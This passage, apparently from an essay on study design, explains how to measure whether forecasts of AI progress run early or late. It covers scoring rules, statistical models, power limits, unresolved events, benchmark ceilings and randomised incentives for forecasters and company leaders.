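Each forecaster can answer only some of the questions, as in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running comparison of AI models and people as forecasters. It gave 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters 20 questions each, drawn at random from a set of 200. On average, 49 members of the public and eight superforecasters answered each question. A company leader could answer four matched pairs in about half an hour. The team should assign whole pairs, so that each person's general tendency to forecast too early or too late affects both types of question equally.

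Everyone should see the same definitions, past values and trend, but nobody else's forecasts, because a shared forecast would make the groups' answers more alike. ForecastBench shows participants the current market price for some questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) quotes a superforecaster who wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". AI models rely on the price even more. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its instructions.

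AI forecasters could form one more group. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that every year they too have expected AI progress to come later than it did. They can answer hundreds of questions cheaply, which makes them useful for testing a question set. They have no shares or clients, though they learned from text by people who do.

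For each question, participants give the values they think the result has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. A proper scoring rule for these values weights errors by their direction. For the 75% value, the penalty is 0.75 times the distance if the result is higher and 0.25 times the distance if it is lower. Suppose a forecaster sees a 75% chance of a result below 80 and considers raising the answer from 80 to 81. The penalty would rise by 0.25 three times in four and fall by 0.75 one time in four, so the forecaster would gain nothing on average. The team should divide each penalty by the trend's typical error, or questions measured in billions of dollars will outweigh questions measured in percentages.

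If the team adds yes-or-no questions, it should pay people by the Brier score, not the newer Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100% × (1 − √Brier score). They say the index still rewards honest reports, but a reader correctly objected that for a single question it depends only on the absolute error. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if they report 30% and 0.30 if they report 0%. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows, but a leader who answers only a few would have a reason to exaggerate.

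### The statistical model

When the questions settle, the team calculates an outcome percentile for every answer and fits this model:

outcome percentile = average + question-type effect + group effect + interaction + forecaster term + question term + leftover noise

The question-type effect measures how much later forecasts are on benchmarks than on impact, averaged over the groups. The group effect measures how much later one group's forecasts are than another's, averaged over both question types. The interaction measures whether the gap between question types differs from group to group. The forecaster term accounts for people whose forecasts are generally later or earlier than those of the rest of their group, and the question term accounts for results that surprised everybody.

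Suppose the averages come out like this.

| | Benchmark questions | Impact questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasters | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Company leaders | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | |

The overall average is 0.50. Benchmark questions add 0.15 and impact questions subtract 0.15, while tournament forecasters add 0.10 and company leaders subtract 0.10. The interaction is zero because the gap between question types is 0.30 in both groups of forecasters. The usual comparison is between tournament forecasters on benchmarks and company leaders on impact, which gives a gap of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Of that, 0.30 comes from the type of question and 0.20 from the people.

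In this example the tournament forecasters are nearly unbiased on impact, at 0.45, and the leaders are nearly unbiased on benchmarks, at 0.55. Each group has a bad reputation because people quote its forecasts on the type of question where it does worse.

When there is an interaction, the split depends on whether we change the question or the people first. Suppose the leaders had averaged 0.35 on benchmarks instead of 0.55. If we change the question first, the average goes from 0.75 to 0.45 to 0.25, and the question accounts for 0.30. If we change the people first, it goes from 0.75 to 0.35 to 0.25, and the question accounts for 0.10. The model's estimate is the midpoint, 0.20. The team should publish all four averages so that nobody mistakes the midpoint for the question's effect in either group.

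| Explanation | What the results would look like |
|---|---|
| Different kinds of question | Every group is later on benchmarks than on impact |
| Different people | One group is later than another on both types |
| Different incentives | The same people give different answers when the team changes their rewards |
| Selection of what people remember | The gap is large among widely quoted forecasts and small in the full set |

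Part of the group effect could still come from rewards, because leaders who fill in a confidential form still own shares. Measuring that part takes a separate experiment.

An outcome percentile also shows the direction of an error but not its size. Suppose two forecasters both expect a score of 60 and the result is 70. The outcome percentile is 0.98 for a forecaster with a standard deviation of 5 and 0.69 for a less confident one with a standard deviation of 20, even though both missed by ten points. So the team should also report how far the result was from each median forecast, measured in typical trend errors.

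### Why questions limit the precision

For a well-calibrated forecaster, outcome percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is 1/√12, or 0.289. With 12 independent questions of each type, the average percentile for each type has a standard error of 0.289/√12 = 0.083. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √2 × 0.083, or about 0.12.

Recruiting more people hardly changes this, because they are all forecasting the same results, and an unexpected jump in a test score will surprise them all. The table assumes that individuals' percentiles on the same question also vary around the group's average, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

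| Questions of each type | 1 forecaster | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 48 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With 12 questions of each type, a measured gap of 0.30 would have a 95% range from about 0.07 to 0.53. The team could say that forecasts were later on benchmarks, but not whether the difference was trivial or very large. The team would need about 15 independent questions of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.30, and nearly 60 for a gap of 0.15.

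Differences between groups are much easier to measure, because both groups face the same surprises, which cancel. If 50 people per group answer all 24 questions, and individuals' general lean has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the group difference is about 0.02. That figure applies only to those 24 questions. The difference on new questions is less certain, because groups may disagree more on some subjects than others, as LEAP's experts and superforecasters did on robotaxis and drugs.

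A repeat of the study should use new questions as well as new people. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes this argument for psychology, where researchers often recruit new volunteers but show them the same pictures or words. If the original result came from an unusual set of items, a repeat with the same items will reproduce that result.

Luck also limits what rankings of individual forecasters can show. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions have to differ by more than 0.02 for luck to be an implausible explanation. The writer had won a tournament by a margin of 0.002.

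These figures assume that outcomes are independent, and AI outcomes seldom are. Suppose the surprises on any two questions of the same type have a correlation of 0.3. Then 12 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones, and the standard error of the gap doubles to 0.24. Even with 100 questions of each type, it would only fall to 0.23. Some experts told Alexander that the repeated underestimates of AI don't need explaining. Correlation is one way they could be right, since a single unexpected burst of progress can make a whole list of forecasts too late.

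If fast progress also raises revenue and adoption, some of the shared surprise will cancel when the team subtracts one type from the other. Repeating the comparison over several years would help more. Five yearly rounds of 12 questions per type, each with its own shared surprise, would cut the standard error from 0.24 to about 0.11, which a single round can't do however many questions it has.

### Events that haven't happened and tests that run out

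Some questions are about when an event will happen, and the event may not have happened by the day of the analysis. Dropping these unresolved questions makes forecasts look too late.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and three of them do. Those three happened within the earliest 30% of the forecaster's distribution, so their outcome percentiles fall between 0.70 and 1 and average about 0.85. An analyst who scores only those three would call the forecaster badly biased. The other seven percentiles lie between 0 and 0.70 and average about 0.35. Across all ten, the average is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.50, as expected for a calibrated forecaster.

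The simplest solution is to ask forecasters for a value on a fixed date, because every such question eventually gets an answer. If the team needs forecasts of when events will happen, it should keep events that haven't happened yet in the analysis and record only the range in which each percentile must lie, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

Another method, which ForecastBench uses for market questions that haven't settled, is to score each forecast against the crowd's latest forecast. This works reasonably well if the crowd is close to the truth, but a study of the crowd's bias can't assume that it is. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Scoring people against that crowd in August would have rewarded forecasts that turned out to be wrong in September.

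Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. Models have already reached 94% on FrontierMath, so a question about its score in 2030 leaves little to measure. Asking when a score will first pass 90% is more informative, because it still shows whether a forecaster was off by one year or five.

A benchmark's real ceiling may be below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, are faulty. The models Epoch AI has run have together solved only 87% of the test's problems, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. On RE-Bench, the machine-learning test, the highest possible average is about 1.82, and some respondents forecast more than that. The team should print the ceiling beside each question. Otherwise some forecasts will look early only because the forecasters didn't know the highest possible score.

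The recorded best score can also be too low because nobody has tested the best model. RE-Bench's result for 2025 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. A team with a modest budget can prevent this by running its chosen tests on the leading models on the resolution date.

### Who chooses the questions, and how to count them

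AI Digest chose five tests related to AI research for its survey because it wanted to track the kind of future described in the *AI 2027* scenario. AI companies probably try to raise their scores on such tests first. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model. Drawing tests at random from the full list avoids favouring those where scores rise quickly or slowly, though published tests are still a selected group, since people rarely publish one that current models already pass.

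The choice of weights also affects the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 58% to 66% of the pace in their scenario when they averaged over categories of prediction. When they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They give reasons for preferring the first method, but a team should fix its weights in advance, because it can always find reasons for a choice it makes after seeing both answers.

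Revenue questions need the same treatment. Suppose the 12 impact questions average 0.45, and the three about revenue average 0.90. The other nine then average 0.30.

| Treatment of the three revenue questions | Benchmark average | Impact average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Left out | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Moved in with the benchmarks | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Reclassifying three questions widens the gap by half, even though no forecast changes. The team should therefore keep revenue under impact, as the definition requires, and publish separate results for revenue, adoption, productivity, jobs and public concern. It should also decide whether to ask about one company or the whole industry. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, but by July the combined revenue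 of OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the superforecasters' figure for December.

Some questions will have to be voided, like AI Digest's question about OpenAI's persuasion rating. If impact questions are voided more often than benchmark questions, the remaining impact questions may be the ones with the cleanest data, and those most resemble benchmarks. The team should report how many questions of each type it voided.

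### Difficulty adjustments and skipped questions

Researchers who compare forecasters usually adjust for the difficulty of the questions. ForecastBench has to, because its superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and newer AI models have answered different ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = raw Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

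On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market scored 0.25 on one question and 0.01 on another, and the average difficulty is 0.13. A forecaster who scored 0.20 on the first question gets an adjusted score of 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.08, and one who scored 0.06 on the second gets 0.06 − 0.01 + 0.13 = 0.18. Lower is better, so the adjustment puts the first forecaster ahead, despite the worse raw score.

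This is sensible for comparing people, but it removes the average difference between question types. In the worked example, the two groups together average 0.65 on benchmarks and 0.35 on impact. If an analyst subtracts each question's average, the tournament forecasters score +0.10 on both types and the leaders −0.10 on both. The group difference of 0.20 remains, but the question-type effect of 0.30 disappears. Giving every question its own fixed coefficient has the same result, because those coefficients absorb everything the benchmark questions have in common. The model therefore has to treat the question terms as random draws around the average for their type.

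Adjustment is also shaky when groups answer different questions. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so their ranking depends on a chain of other models that share questions with each of them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls the result partly extrapolated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the benchmark's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, agree. Their *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and announces a new round of superforecaster forecasts for the autumn of 2026.

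Dominus found two further problems in ForecastBench's data. The superforecasters' published index for market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the average difficulty of the question pool had risen. The adjustment also subtracts the market's full error from each score, although forecasters' errors grew only about two-thirds as fast as the market's. This gives a small advantage to people who answer mostly hard questions, though Dominus calculates that it made almost no difference to the superforecasters' result. The institute's own simulations still support adjusting, because adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, against 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The team can avoid most of these problems by assigning questions at random.

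Random assignment works only if people answer the questions they receive, and scoring them by their average gives them a reason to skip some. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 (p = 10%) should skip a question about an event they know has a 30% chance, because the expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 would worsen their average. If impact questions are more uncertain than benchmark questions, people who care about their record will skip impact questions first.

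Researchers have several ways to adjust scores when forecasters answer different questions or start at different times. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares each score with the average and spread of scores on the same question, so that choosing easy questions brings no advantage. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the previous 11 forecasters' median forecast, and ranks only people who answered at least ten questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a contest in which anyone who joined a question late received the median score for the days they had missed.

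All three suit a contest between individuals. In this comparison, filling a leader's gaps with the crowd's median would make leaders' forecasts look more like the crowd's. It is better to pay only for complete sets, leave any gaps empty and publish the share of questions each group skipped, by question type. If leaders skip 40% of the impact questions and 5% of the benchmark questions, readers should see that before any averages.

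### Scoring public claims

Most company leaders won't take part in the study, even if it has a generous budget, so the team also needs to score their public claims. It should draw these at random from complete sources, such as every earnings call in a given year, because a search for memorable claims will select the bold ones.

Several coders then turn each claim into a distribution, without knowing who made it or what happened. Two careful coders might read the same claim differently. For example, Taylor's review quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who wrote in 2025 that an AI company would claim to have built AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year".

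| | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2025 | 10% | 20% |
| Chance by the end of 2026 | 40% | 55% |
| Chance by the end of 2027 | 70% | 90% |
| Outcome percentile if it happened at the end of 2026 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Outcome percentile if it happened at the end of 2027 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The results should include the coders' disagreement as extra uncertainty. If the executives' forecasts look too early under one coder's numbers and unbiased under another's, the claims were too vague to show whether the executives are biased. AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check each of its verdicts independently, and models could also cheaply code thousands of claims this way. But their training data may include the outcomes, so they are safest to use on claims about events that haven't happened yet.

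Better still, the team can rewrite a leader's public claim as a precise question and ask that leader for a probability distribution, which stays sealed until the question resolves. A sealed forecast well below the public claim would suggest that incentives inflated the claim. A refusal is harder to interpret, because leaders may decline for lack of time or on legal advice.

Todd is a rough example of one person who made both public and formal forecasts. In a March 2025 article, Todd projected where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026, and now judges that about three of the figures were on track and three or four were too slow. The two formal LEAP forecasts that Todd got wrong were also too slow. So there is no sign that Todd exaggerated in public. But Todd wasn't selling AI models, and the two sets of questions only partly overlapped.

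### Randomising the rewards

To isolate the effect of incentives, the team has to assign both payment and visibility at random. Forecasters receive either a flat fee or money for accuracy. Their forecasts stay anonymous permanently, carry their names but stay sealed until the question resolves, or are published immediately under their names, with a press release about the most striking.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
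|---|---|
| Anonymous against named but sealed | Concern for one's record changes forecasts |
| Named but sealed against published at once | The prospect of attention or sales changes forecasts |
| Flat fee against money for accuracy | Pay changes honesty, effort or both |

Paying for accuracy could change forecasts by making people more honest or by making them think harder. To separate these effects, the team can pay a third group a flat fee but require them to spend 20 minutes on each answer and give a written reason. If their forecasts match those of the people paid for accuracy, the extra thought explains the change. Money will matter little to rich executives, so the visibility conditions are more important for company leaders.

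This experiment can be analysed before the outcomes are known. Rewards are assigned at random, so any systematic difference between the groups' forecasts is an effect of the rewards. The number of people matters more than the number of questions, because everyone forecasts the same unknown outcomes.

Each leader can serve as their own comparison by answering 12 questions for immediate publication and 12 anonymously, with the questions assigned at random. Suppose the effect of publicity on forecasts varies between leaders with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each comparison on one question has noise with a standard deviation of 1, both in units of the ordinary spread of forecasts on a question. With 30 leaders, the standard error of the average shift is then about 0.09, small enough to detect a shift of a quarter of the ordinary spread. Recruiting 30 company leaders would be difficult, but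 it is more realistic than finding 60 independent questions.

If publicity raises leaders' impact forecasts but not their benchmark forecasts, the interaction in the main study probably comes from salesmanship. If it changes neither, the leaders probably believe their forecasts, at least to the extent that they trust the promise of anonymity.

In surveys about inflation, economists have randomly chosen which respondents to pay for accuracy. Paying them reduced both exaggeratedly high forecasts and disagreement between people. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI forecasts. LEAP would be a convenient place to start, because the Forecasting Research Institute could reuse some questions from LEAP's fourth survey, where it asked the same panel about AI research, company valuations and hiring. The institute would still have to recruit the company leaders.
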